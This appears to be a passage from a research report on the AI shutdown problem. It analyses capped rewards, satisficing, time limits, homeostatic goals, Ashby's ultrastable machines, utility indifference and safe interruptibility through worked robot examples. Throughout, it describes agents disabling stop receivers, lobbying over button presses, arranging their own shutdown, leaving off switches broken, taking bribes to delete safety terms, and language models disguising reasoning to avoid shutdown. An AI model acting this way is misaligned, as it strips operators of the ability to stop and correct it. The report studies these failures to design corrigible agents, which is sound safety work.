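A designer might try to remove the incentive by capping the robot's reward. Suppose the robot receives 1 if it stays within its charge band for all of the next 100 steps, and 0 otherwise. Extra charge or work cannot raise the reward above 1.

The robot can still raise its chance of getting the 1. Suppose there is a 0.9 percent chance that the operator stops it during those steps and a 0.1 percent chance of a breakdown. Disabling the receiver raises its probability of success from about 0.99 to 0.999. The gain is only 0.009, but the objective includes no penalty for disabling the receiver. For the same reason, the robot might then stockpile spare parts or guard the charger to reduce the remaining 0.001 chance of failure.

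In this case, a penalty of 0.01 for the effort of disabling the receiver would make the robot leave it alone. But if the chance of being stopped were 50 percent, the robot would gain about 0.5 by disabling the receiver and would do so despite the penalty.

The cap does have one advantage. No task can be worth more than 1, so a penalty of more than 1 for disabling the receiver outweighs any possible gain. Without a cap, a task with a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty, including the earlier penalty of 15. Thornley's other objection, that the penalty may not cover every kind of tampering, still applies.

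Satisficing goes further than a cap because the agent stops looking for improvements once it finds an option that is good enough. Suppose any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success is acceptable. Leaving the receiver alone has a 0.99 chance, so the robot has no need to disable it. But disabling it also meets the threshold, so the rule permits both. The kernel with every "off" state as a target had the same gap.

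The rule can also require the robot to disable the receiver. If the operator has a 0.1 chance of pressing the button in each step, a robot with a working receiver has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting 100 steps. Only plans that prevent the shutdown then meet the threshold. The designer could count an authorized stop as success, but that would change the value assigned to being off, and the change would be needed however low the threshold was.

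Satisficing may not last, either. One easy way for a program to keep a shelf stocked might be to write a second program that maximizes the chance of a full shelf, and that plan certainly meets the satisficing rule. A designer can forbid such helpers or require them to respect the same limits, but the rule itself does neither.

### Time limits

If the objective covers only a fixed number of steps, surviving beyond them adds nothing to the robot's total reward. Suppose the robot starts at the charger with a full battery and earns 1 for each step of work at cell 3, and its objective is the undiscounted sum of these rewards over the next N steps. The chance of a press is again 0.1 per step, and disabling the receiver takes one step and 1 unit of charge.

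With N = 5, the robot completes about 1.4 steps of work on average if it leaves the receiver alone and 1 if it disables the receiver first. With N = 6, the figures are 1.98 and 2, so disabling the receiver is slightly better. A limit of five steps would remove the incentive, but the robot would have time for only two steps of work.

A short limit also weakens maintenance. The robot can do seven steps of work on one battery, and even if presses never happen, a plan that includes recharging gets more work done only when N is at least 20. At this chance of a press, no limit is therefore both short enough to make the robot leave its receiver alone and long enough to make it recharge.

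The designer can require the robot to be back at the charger, with some charge left, when time runs out. This solves the maintenance problem for a limit of twelve steps, which gives the robot time for one circuit with three steps of work. But the robot also has time to disable the receiver, charge once to replace the unit this uses, and complete the same circuit. It is then certain to get three steps of work, compared with an expected 1.98 if it leaves the receiver on.

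Time limits work better when shutdown is rare or tampering is slow. If disabling the receiver took thirty steps, a robot with a twelve-step limit would gain nothing by trying. But the designer would have to be sure the robot had no quicker way to avoid a stop. A robot that starts a new twelve-step task as soon as the last one ends must also give no weight to later tasks, or the limit has no effect.

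### The case for homeostatic goals

Living things keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within limits, which is called homeostasis. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have goals of this kind. Each goal has a setpoint, and the agent loses reward for being either above or below it. A simple version is

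reward = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ\*)²

where xᵢ is the current value of a quantity, xᵢ\* its setpoint and wᵢ its weight. Because of the squares, one large deviation costs more than several small ones with the same total, so the agent cannot neglect one need while it perfects another.

Pihlakas gives three reasons why such an agent should be easier to interrupt. First, once it has reached its setpoints, it has little more to gain, so it can rest and has no strong reason to prevent new tasks. Second, its design assumes that people may change the setpoints, which makes planning far ahead less useful. Third, its goals can include being agreeable and avoiding harm to its operators, which would act as a partial off switch.

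The first argument is sound for a task that can be finished. An agent that has made the hundred paperclips it was asked for may have no further reason to stay on. Self-maintenance is never finished, because the agent's battery will need charging again tomorrow. Pihlakas concedes that goals with a limit at each moment can be unlimited across time, and gives the human need for novelty as an example.

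For the small robot, suppose the setpoint is 7 units and the discount factor is 0.95. The robot has no action for waiting, so the best it can do at the charger is to alternate between working and charging, which moves its charge through 7, 6, 9 and 8. Whether it would accept being stopped depends on how the designer scores a stopped robot:

| Score for a stopped robot | Charge when stopped | Worth of being stopped | Worth of running on |
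|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | −29 |
| As if its charge were 0 | 7 | −980 | −29 |
| By the charge left in the battery | 7 | 0 | −29 |
| By the charge left in the battery | 10 | −180 | −39 |

The robot behaves the same way while running in every row, but it would favor being stopped in two of them and resist it in the others. Under the second scoring, it has a much stronger incentive to disable its receiver than the robot that earned 1 per step for work. Which case applies could depend on a software default, such as a charge sensor reading 0 when the power is off.

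The second argument works only if the agent accepts changes to its setpoints without trying to influence them. If the robot judges the future by its present setpoint of 7, a change would leave it worse off, so it has reason to prevent one. If it judges the future by whatever setpoint the operator chooses, it has reason to persuade the operator to choose 10, because it could then stay at the charger with a full battery forever without any deviation. Pihlakas says that agents should neither resist nor induce such changes, and that the details still need work.

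The goal in the third argument has a finite weight, so it has the same flaw as the earlier goal of pleasing the operator. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes many safety goals as soft constraints, which an agent may trade off only slightly. The paper also considers giving some safety goals strict priority, which is closer to the ranking requirement. A later section examines this option.

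Homeostatic goals remove one reason for a robot to resist shutdown, the prospect of gaining reward without limit by continuing to work. The designer still has to set the value the objective assigns to being stopped.

### Language models that were given setpoints

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded goals over a long series of decisions. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through four text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model in each simulation. At every step, the model received the full history of its actions and rewards.

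In the simplest test of homeostasis, each of the two models chose how much to consume at each step, and a random change then moved the level up or down. A model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. Both models mostly succeeded.

They did much worse with two such levels at once, although the levels did not affect each other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both under control for about 40 steps, then started consuming too much of the second resource and ended the trial 227 units above the target. In another, it raised its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at a time until the level was almost 11,000 units too high. At step 99, it consumed 325 units, for a reward of 325, and incurred a penalty of about 110,000.

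Another simulation offered two resources with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten available units into the first resource at every step from the eleventh onward, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results, but some trials still failed in the same way.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose print selected examples but no overall failure rates, so it is hard to say how common the failures were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some trials succeeded to the end, but that a model which had gone wrong usually did not recover. It suggests several possible causes, including a model's tendency to imitate its own recent actions and training that combines different goals in a simple sum. The experiments did not test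 these explanations, and none of the simulations included a shutdown order.

These failures differ from those of the small robot, which maximizes exactly the objective it has. GPT-4o mini was scoring very badly on the objective it was given, so a better formula would not necessarily have helped, but a constraint outside the model could have. In the trial that ended almost 11,000 units too high, a one-line rule blocking consumption whenever the level was above its target would have prevented the runaway increase, whatever the model proposed.

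## Ultrastable systems: self-maintenance without a goal

An agent with a homeostatic reward still maximizes a score, and computing a viability kernel requires a model of the system to be protected. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described a machine that keeps itself within limits without a score or a model. He wanted to explain how animals learn. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. The nerve cells that control its legs cannot recognize a fire, so Ashby asked why the connections between them should change for the better.

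### A fast loop and a slow loop

Ashby's ultrastable system has two feedback loops. In the fast loop, an animal and its surroundings act on each other. How the animal responds depends on settings inside it, such as the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. The slow loop changes these settings in response to essential variables, such as body temperature or blood sugar, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. While they do, the settings stay the same. When one leaves its limits, the settings jump to new values at random, and they keep jumping until the variable returns to its limits and stays there.

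Ashby calls such a system ultrastable. Suppose someone connects an aircraft's autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round. After a small disturbance, an ordinary autopilot keeps making the roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable one also makes it worse at first, but the growing roll triggers new settings until one levels the plane.

The principle is almost a tautology: a setting lasts as long as it keeps the essential variable within its limits. Ashby compares this to natural selection. The process guarantees success only if a suitable setting exists and the system survives until it finds one. In the 1960 edition, Ashby wrote that every isolated system whose present state determines its future moves toward equilibrium. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never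 settle.

Whether such a machine has a goal depends partly on what "goal" means. Principia Cybernetica Web's *HOMEOSTAT* allows that the essential values may be read as a goal, and Ashby uses the word for whatever the limits make the system seek. But Di Paolo (2006) writes in *A framework for adaptive behaviour* that Ashby starts from a purposeless machine, so that purposeful behavior becomes something to explain. The machine doesn't predict anything, and it has no goal in the sense that matters for shutdown because it doesn't compare outcomes or rank one above another.

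### The homeostat

In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, which worked this way. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the center, and the current pushed on the other magnets through coils. The four magnet positions were the variables to keep within limits, which lay about 45 degrees from the center.

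The strength and direction of the pushes depended on the settings. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose electrical values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet passed its limit, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back within it.

Ashby then let one unit of the machine act on itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. After a second reversal, three settings failed and the fourth worked.

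In another experiment, three units formed a ring, with the first acting on the second, the second on the third and the third on the first. Ashby reversed the link from the second to the third. A stepping switch that controlled only the link from the first to the second then moved until it reached a setting that reversed that link too. The two reversals canceled out, and the ring was stable again.

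Ashby also tried complications he hadn't thought of until the machine was finished. He joined two magnets with a light glass fiber so they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that were stable with the fiber in place. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that the homeostat could adapt when someone cut a wire, since the switch could connect a different circuit.

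An ultrastable system takes far less design than one in which every connection must be set correctly. Ashby estimates that the designer of a stable linear system with a thousand variables must adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly, while an ultrastable system of the same size requires only about six specifications. However, the homeostat has no memory of earlier solutions. If it adapts to one arrangement and then to another, it has to search all over again when the first returns.

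### How long the search takes

At three seconds per combination, the homeostat would need almost two weeks to try all 390,625. It usually had to try very few, because many combinations were stable. Larger systems have to try many more.

Ashby first considers a system that needs one setting to suit several environments. Suppose a random setting has a 1 in 10 chance of suiting any one environment, and the system takes a second on average to find one that does. Finding a setting that suits three environments would then take 100 seconds on average, and finding one that suits twenty would take about 320 billion years.

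He then considers a system of N parts, each with a probability p of becoming stable in any second. The time the whole system needs depends on whether parts can keep their successes while the others go on searching:

| How the parts must succeed | Average time | With N = 1,000 and p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
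| Each on its own, all searching at once | On the order of 1/p | A few seconds |

Ashby's printed figures for the last two rows, 8 minutes and half a second, don't match his formulas. The formula 1/p gives an average of 2 seconds for a single part, and the slowest of a thousand parts takes about 11 seconds. These differences don't affect his conclusion that a large system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts can succeed separately. A crystal grows in a similar way, with each molecule joining when it happens to be in the right position. It would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once.

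Separate parts also learn separately. Ashby cites an experiment in which a sea anemone, fed from one side of its mouth, learned within about ten trials to reject filter paper soaked in meat juice. When the experimenter moved to the other side, that side had to learn to reject the paper too.

### What a stop button selects for

Ashby's theory is about brains, and applying it to authorized shutdown is this report's extension. One of his experiments does come close to the shutdown case. He connected two units so that the first acted on the second through the second's stepping switch, and repeatedly pushed the first unit's magnet through a fixed angle. At first, each push drove the second magnet past its limit, and the switch changed the link between the units. After the fourth change, the link was too weak for a push to have that effect, so the setting stayed and the machine was now insensitive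 to the operator's pushes. Ashby uses this to explain habituation, the tendency of animals to respond less and less to a repeated stimulus.

Suppose the small robot's settings determine when it moves, works and charges, and how its receiver handles signals. A slow loop with its own small battery monitors the robot's charge and the voltage at its motors to deal with a worn battery or a broken cable. When either is outside its limits, the slow loop draws one of 100 settings at random every three seconds. Twenty keep the robot charged and leave the receiver working. Another five keep it charged but bypass the receiver. The other 75 leave the receiver working but let the charge fall too low. For now, assume a bad setting never strands the robot.

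While the operator holds down the stop button, a signal to the receiver keeps the motor voltage at zero. This has the same effect on the slow loop as a broken cable, so the loop starts drawing new settings. Only the five settings that bypass the receiver restore the voltage, and the loop takes 20 draws on average, or about a minute, to reach one. The motors then start again with the button still pressed. Since that setting also keeps the robot charged, nothing triggers another change.

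A latching switch makes each stop last by keeping the power off until the operator resets the switch by hand. But pressing the button still sets off a search. When the operator restarts the robot, the search continues until it reaches a setting that keeps the robot charged, and one in five of those settings bypasses the receiver. If the operator stops the robot every evening, it will start ignoring the button after five evenings on average, and the chance that this happens within ten evenings is 89 percent.

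The robot that earned a reward for work predicted the first press and disabled its receiver beforehand. The ultrastable robot makes no predictions, so it develops resistance only through use of the stop button. Every test of the button gives the slow loop another chance to find a way around it, so regular testing carries a risk here even though it is good practice with most machines. A test would at least reveal a receiver that had already been bypassed.

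Like Shkolnikov's controllers, the ultrastable robot meets the ranking requirement only because it ranks nothing, and it still fails the stopping requirement. As *Mortal Computation* says of the homeostat, the parts that select do not understand what they select. Whether the robot also fails the non-influence requirement depends on whether acting *to* block an order requires intent. The robot does not intend to block orders, but it keeps the bypass because the bypass stops them from taking effect. In practice this is close enough to intent, since the operator's button no longer works. A single machine can acquire this resistance within its own lifetime, without selection across a population.

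The same selection can also make a robot behave better. Ashby acted as a "trainer" to three units of the homeostat. He wanted the second magnet to move the opposite way from the first. Whenever he moved the first and the second moved the same way, he punished the machine by pushing the third past its limit. After two punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it continued to do so.

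An operator might similarly press the stop button whenever the small robot blocks a doorway. Settings that keep it out of doorways would end the presses, but so would settings that bypass the receiver. If 15 of the 20 good settings keep the robot out of doorways and the other five bypass the receiver, one robot in four ends up with a stop button that doesn't work.

Long search times offer some protection, since a large system whose parts all affect one another might never find a setting that bypasses the button and still meets its other needs. But such a system could hardly maintain itself either. If the receiver has its own slow loop, it can search without disturbing the rest of the robot. If one in ten of the receiver's settings ignores the stop signal, and each press triggers one new setting, it takes ten presses on average to reach one that ignores the signal, however many other parts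 the robot has.

### Three repairs and who controls the limits

The button could cut power to both the motors and the slow loop. Pressing it would then not trigger a search, provided the motor voltage returns to normal before the slow loop resumes checking it. This repair leaves the designer in control of the limits and assumes that no setting can restore the slow loop's power.

The repair stops button presses from selecting for resistance, but resistance can still arise by accident. In an ordinary search for a way to stay charged, one in five of the successful settings bypasses the receiver. The designer can exclude these settings by making a working receiver an essential variable too. But without the power cut, no setting would then satisfy all the limits during a press. If the button didn't latch, the search would continue for as long as the operator held it down, and the motors would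 run for three seconds in one trial out of twenty.

Ashby shows that an operator who moves the limits decides what the system seeks. In one example, a system keeps its input between 0 and 10, and that input is 5a − 20, where a is a quantity in its surroundings. The system therefore settles on behavior that keeps a between 4 and 6. If the operator changes the input to 5a + 5, the system searches again until it keeps a between −1 and 1.

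An operator could use this by widening the slow loop's limits, before pressing the button, to include zero voltage as well as the normal voltage. If the limits included only zero, a running robot would be outside them, and it would try random settings with its motors on until one happened to switch it off.

This repair assumes that only the operator can change the limits or the sensors that the slow loop relies on. Ashby imagines a mobile machine that seeks bright places. It seeks red places if its sensor has a red filter and green places if the filter is green, so anyone who can change the filter can redirect the machine. The robot's own settings might also alter its sensor readings. If a setting makes the voltage sensor stick at a normal reading, the search ends at that setting, whatever the voltage is. And if the operator's message about the limits arrives through the receiver, a setting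 that bypasses the receiver also blocks the message.

The designer could make "off" a resting state by permanently widening the voltage limits, so that a stopped robot is always within them. After a press, the slow loop would then have nothing to correct. But it would also no longer respond to a broken motor cable, and the robot could switch itself off, as it could when the viability kernel accepted every "off" state. The remedy is again to accept only authorized stops, which here means giving the slow loop a record of orders that the robot's settings can't alter or forge.

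All three repairs therefore depend on keeping something out of the slow loop's reach, whether that is a power line, a set of limits or a record of orders. This is difficult because a random search can exploit any connection that affects an essential variable, including one the designer doesn't know about. For example, Ashby had not designed the homeostat to use a glass fiber, but its new settings relied on one.

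### Lethal trials and misplaced limits

Even with no stop button, an ultrastable robot may not survive its search for a setting that works. Ashby's method requires each trial to last long enough for success to show, but not so long that a bad setting does serious damage, and for the small robot there may be no trial length that meets both conditions.

Suppose the robot is at cell 3 with 7 units of charge when it starts trying new settings. With the right setting, it drives home in three steps and arrives with 4 units. One step of charging brings it back to 7, and a second brings it to 10. A slow loop that waits fewer than five steps would discard the right setting before the charge had risen above its starting level. But if a wrong setting keeps the robot working at cell 3 for five steps, it has 2 units left, too few to get home. The robot therefore has to find the right setting on its first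 try, and only one setting in four keeps it charged.

Gradual warnings don't help if the danger is sudden. Ashby imagines connecting the homeostat to a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the center as soon as they pass through some arbitrary state. Until then nothing is out of limits, so the machine does nothing to avoid that state. A robot at the top of a staircase has much the same problem. The designer could let the slow loop try only actions that a viability kernel allows, but computing the kernel requires a model, which ultrastability was supposed to make unnecessary.

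The system can't work out which variables are essential. Two of the six items in Ashby's specification require that someone or something define the essential variables, and that the settings change before those variables reach lethal limits. In animals, Ashby leaves both to the genes. He describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had crawled on rocks until her hands and knees were torn, and her mother several times found her leaning against a hot stove. Her injuries did not change her behavior. Similarly, a robot that monitors its charge but not its motor temperature won't change its behavior when the motor overheats.

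Di Paolo asks how a variable can be essential if it can leave its limits without causing death. Ashby's two sets of limits partly answer this, since an animal can pass the point at which its settings change and still be alive. But they don't explain how to choose that point for a new machine.

*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) instead treats essential variables as internal norms that a system reorganizes itself to preserve. This may describe a living thing well, because its limits follow from what keeps it alive. It is less convincing for the small robot, whose designer could just as easily have chosen different limits.

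### Later robots and a proposal for AI agents

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that approach lights. Each artificial neuron had limits on its activity, and its connections could change only when the activity left those limits. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots that reached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within limits. He then swapped their left and right vision. The robots could no longer find the lights, and in most cases this pushed neurons out of their limits and caused their connections to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached lights again.

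Shkolnikov's populations recovered from a similar swap by replacing controllers, whereas each of Di Paolo's robots changed its own connections. But a neuron's limits don't refer to light, so the robots' recovery depended on a link that evolution had built between finding lights and keeping neurons stable. A robot without that link might stabilize its neurons and never find another light. Di Paolo calls the results promising but preliminary.

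Battle (2015) built a physical version of Ashby's light-seeking machine, described in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Two homeostat units drove the left and right motors of a wheeled robot, and the main essential variable was the light level. If a three-second trial ended with a variable outside its limits, the robot changed its settings at random. A setting counted as stable after 20 successful trials, which took one minute.

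The robot found many stable settings, but many of them made it spin on the spot, which is an easy way to keep the light constant. Like the small robot that stayed at its charger, a spinning robot keeps within its limits without doing anything useful. Battle was more interested in a setting that made the robot circle the lamp in reverse, once every 6.7 seconds. Battle also programmed it to back away after hitting the lamp and to return to a set distance if it strayed too far, so it did not have to discover these rescue behaviors.

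Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose using cybernetics to design AI agents built on language models. They address goal drift, in which an agent gradually loses track of its original task over thousands of steps. A fast loop would keep the agent on its task, for example by periodically restoring the original instructions to its working text. If the agent still kept leaving the acceptable region, a slow loop would revise the region itself. It might reformulate the goal, divide it into new subgoals or ask a human overseer for clarification.

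Wang and colleagues present this as Ashby's ultrastability, but Ashby's homeostat changed its behavior and kept its limits fixed, while their slow loop changes the limits. This difference matters for shutdown. If the agent always asks the overseer before revising the limits, a person remains in control, much as in the repair where the operator moves the limits. If the agent can revise them by itself, it might treat repeated stop orders as a sign that its goal needs reformulating, and the new goal might not allow for shutdown.

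## Paying for shutdown and deferring to the operator

An ultrastable machine has no preference about shutdown for a designer to correct. An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has one, and early research on corrigibility tried to change it. Soares and colleagues listed five desiderata for such an agent's utility function:

- It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
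- It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
- It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It gives the agent an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown orders.
- In all other respects, the agent maximizes its normal utility function.

The list includes the stopping and non-influence requirements but does not require the agent to keep itself running. The small robot recharges only if its normal utility function makes that worthwhile. The list also omits repairing broken safety measures, which Soares and colleagues include in their informal description of corrigibility. Thorstad also sets repair aside as beyond the scope of the shutdown problem.

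### Compensating the agent for a press

Suppose a designer has written two utility functions, U_N for normal operation and U_S for shutting down. The simplest way to combine them is to apply U_N until someone presses the shutdown button and U_S from then on. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if shutting down yields too little utility, and to cause one if it yields too much.

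*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how a small difference in reward can lead an agent to try to influence when it is interrupted. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car. After people press a button to end petrol production, it can earn only from electric cars. The agent can also spend some of its capacity on lobbying for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a later press when electric cars earned 1.5 each after the press, and for an earlier one when they earned 2.5. When they earned 2, the same as petrol cars, it did not lobby.

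Utility indifference replaces the fixed payoff with one that the agent calculates for itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent takes an action a, learns whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

and the compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

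The compensation, f(a), adds what the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts what it expects from shutting down, so its expected total is the same whether or not the button is pressed. After a press, the agent can no longer change f(a), so only U_S affects its choice and it shuts down.

Suppose the small robot scores 0 for being stopped, and each button press adds compensation equal to the reward it would have received by continuing. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, the compensation is 20. Leaving the receiver alone is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, however often the operator presses the button, while disabling the receiver is still worth 19. Without compensation, leaving it alone was worth only 6.9. The compensation exists only in the calculation the robot uses to choose its actions.

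Compensation also makes the robot more likely to recharge, because a compensated agent acts as if it believed that no press would come. In this example, the robot again has to manage its battery, can earn rewards only at cell 3 and cannot tamper with its receiver. The chance of a press is 0.1 per step. Without compensation, working until the battery is flat has a value of 2.9 and repeating the twelve-step circuit has a value of 1.9, because the operator will probably stop the robot before it can use the extra charge. With compensation, the values are 5.2 and 5.3, so the robot recharges. But compensation doesn't guarantee self-maintenance. At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot runs its battery flat with or without it.

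Ignoring future presses can also be wasteful. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent interrupted production to improve its petrol line in the last step before the button press, so it never used the improvement. A compensated robot due to be retired tomorrow might similarly fit new tires today.

### Why the robot neglects its own off switch

Now suppose the receiver is already broken and repairing it would take one step. Repairing it is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, while ignoring the fault and working is worth 20, so the robot leaves the receiver broken.

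Scoring −1,000 whenever the robot keeps running after a press would not prevent this, because the formula subtracts the expected value of U_S. A robot with a broken receiver would receive compensation of 20 + 1,000 = 1,020, so its total after a press would still be 20. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however large the punishment is and however little the repair would lower the robot's score.

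The same result applies to helpers and successors. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing control software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines obey shutdown orders takes any extra time or computing power, the agent will leave that feature out.

An indifferent agent may also disable its button for a minor benefit. If the button's receiver used so much power that the robot lost a tenth of its work, leaving the receiver on would be worth 18 and disabling it 19. The robot would then disable the button to save energy. Holtman found that the factory agent left the button alone if interfering with it lowered that step's car production by 1 percent. If interfering raised production by 1 percent, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it.

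Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to disable. In one design, a remote center keeps sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent treats their absence as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the messages or steal the key. A corroded receiver would then stop the small robot instead of leaving it beyond the operator's control. But the robot would still have no reason to repair the receiver, because it would count the missing messages as a press and expect compensation. It would eventually stop without anyone ordering it to, which fails the maintenance requirement.

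### Managing the news

The compensation formula also rewards an agent for arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck. Soares and colleagues consider a coin toss that gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The formula gives the agent the same 10 after tails, so it now expects 10 overall. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

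The small robot could arrange its own shutdown instead of maintaining itself. Suppose there is an even chance that its battery is worn, and replacing a worn battery takes one step. Planning to replace the battery if necessary is worth 19.5, the average of 20 if it is sound and 19 if it is worn. If the robot can instead arrange, without using a step, for someone to press the button whenever the battery proves worn, the formula values that plan at 20, so the robot prefers being stopped to being repaired.

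Fixing the weights of the two cases does not help. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, describes an agent that gives a weight of 0.75 to the case where the button is not pressed and 0.25 to the case where it is, whatever their real probabilities. This agent has reason to buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, because its calculation would then treat the ticket as having a 75 percent chance of winning.

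### Later versions of indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, at first set the compensation to the best expected value of U_N minus the best expected value of U_S. According to Arbital, an agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason under this rule to keep its shutdown function, because deleting it makes the outcome after the button is pressed much worse but raises the compensation to match. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's later version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles.

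Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea that the agent can calculate the compensation itself at the moment of the press. In Holtman's version, the compensation depends on the state x in which the press occurs:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here V_N(x) is the value of continuing normally from x, and V_S(x) is the value of acting on the shutdown reward from x. In the coin example, continuing after tails has zero value, so the agent receives no reward for a press after tails and gains nothing by building the arm. The small robot's compensation of 20 was also of this kind.

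Holtman's agent protects its shutdown software. Its reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent or something else could change it, but the agent judges every possible future by its current reward function. If a change damaged the shutdown part, a successor would do worse by that current function after the shutdown button was pressed. The compensation would not make up for the damage, because it would still subtract what an undamaged successor could have earned.

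Hardware damage is different because it lowers what even an unspoiled successor could achieve, so the compensation does make up for it. In one simulation, a fault would end the factory's ability to build electric cars, which the agent would need after the button press. The agent let the fault happen, although it could have prevented it by building one fewer car.

Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for shutdown. The agent receives a penalty of 10,000 in any state from which it could not achieve a minimum score after the shutdown button is pressed. The penalty also applies in the imagined future used to calculate the compensation, so the agent cannot avoid it by getting someone to press the button.

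The designer could penalize the small robot at every step when its receiver is broken. Since compensation has removed the gain from avoiding shutdown, the penalty only has to outweigh the lost step of work, so anything above 1/19 (about 0.053) per step is enough. The earlier penalty for disabling the receiver had to exceed 12.1. This seems to justify the extra term, although a longer repair would need a larger penalty. A very large penalty could be harmful because, as Soares and colleagues warn, an agent required to preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what might spend its resources checking it repeatedly.

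The penalty also affected the factory agent's choice of helpers. When the agent could build a second petrol line with either a stoppable or an unstoppable controller at the same price, it chose the stoppable one. But the penalty would not apply to a helper that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer helpers they can redirect, but does not prove that they will.

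The agent will also accept a change to its reward function if the offer is large enough, whereas an agent that met the ranking requirement would refuse any such offer. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete its compensation term. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the press. When a penalty of 10,000 was added for any change to the reward function, the agent refused until the offer passed 5,000 cars.

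*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes an alternative in which the agent can refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. The reward for each action is what the action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. For the small robot, working and accepting is worth 20 plus the bonus, and disabling the receiver is worth at most 19 plus the bonus, so it works and accepts. The agent considers only the reward for its current choice, so it has no reason to protect future rewards. In Hudson's experiments, the method produced corrigible behavior in grid worlds. When used in prompts, it also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

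Under Hudson's method, recharging is worth as much as it would be to a robot that nobody could stop. But repairing the receiver is still worth only 19 plus the bonus, so this robot would neglect it too. Hudson also notes that the agent must lose at least some value if it disrupts the channel for shutdown orders.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions because they have reduced its reward. In Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the operator wants the boxes from outside.

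Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own choices eventually become as good as those of an agent that will never be interrupted again.

Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, each moves its estimate toward a new value:

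| Algorithm | New value | Next action a′ used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The best available |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent actually takes |

If the operator forces a poor action in s′, Q-learning still estimates the value of s′ from the best action there. Sarsa uses the forced action instead, so it may learn to avoid s′.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. Their counterexample has two states. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move back and forth between the two for 1 per step, but it gets no reward when interrupted in the second state. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur on at least half the visits to the second state, moving is worth no more than 1.75,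 so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, during an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

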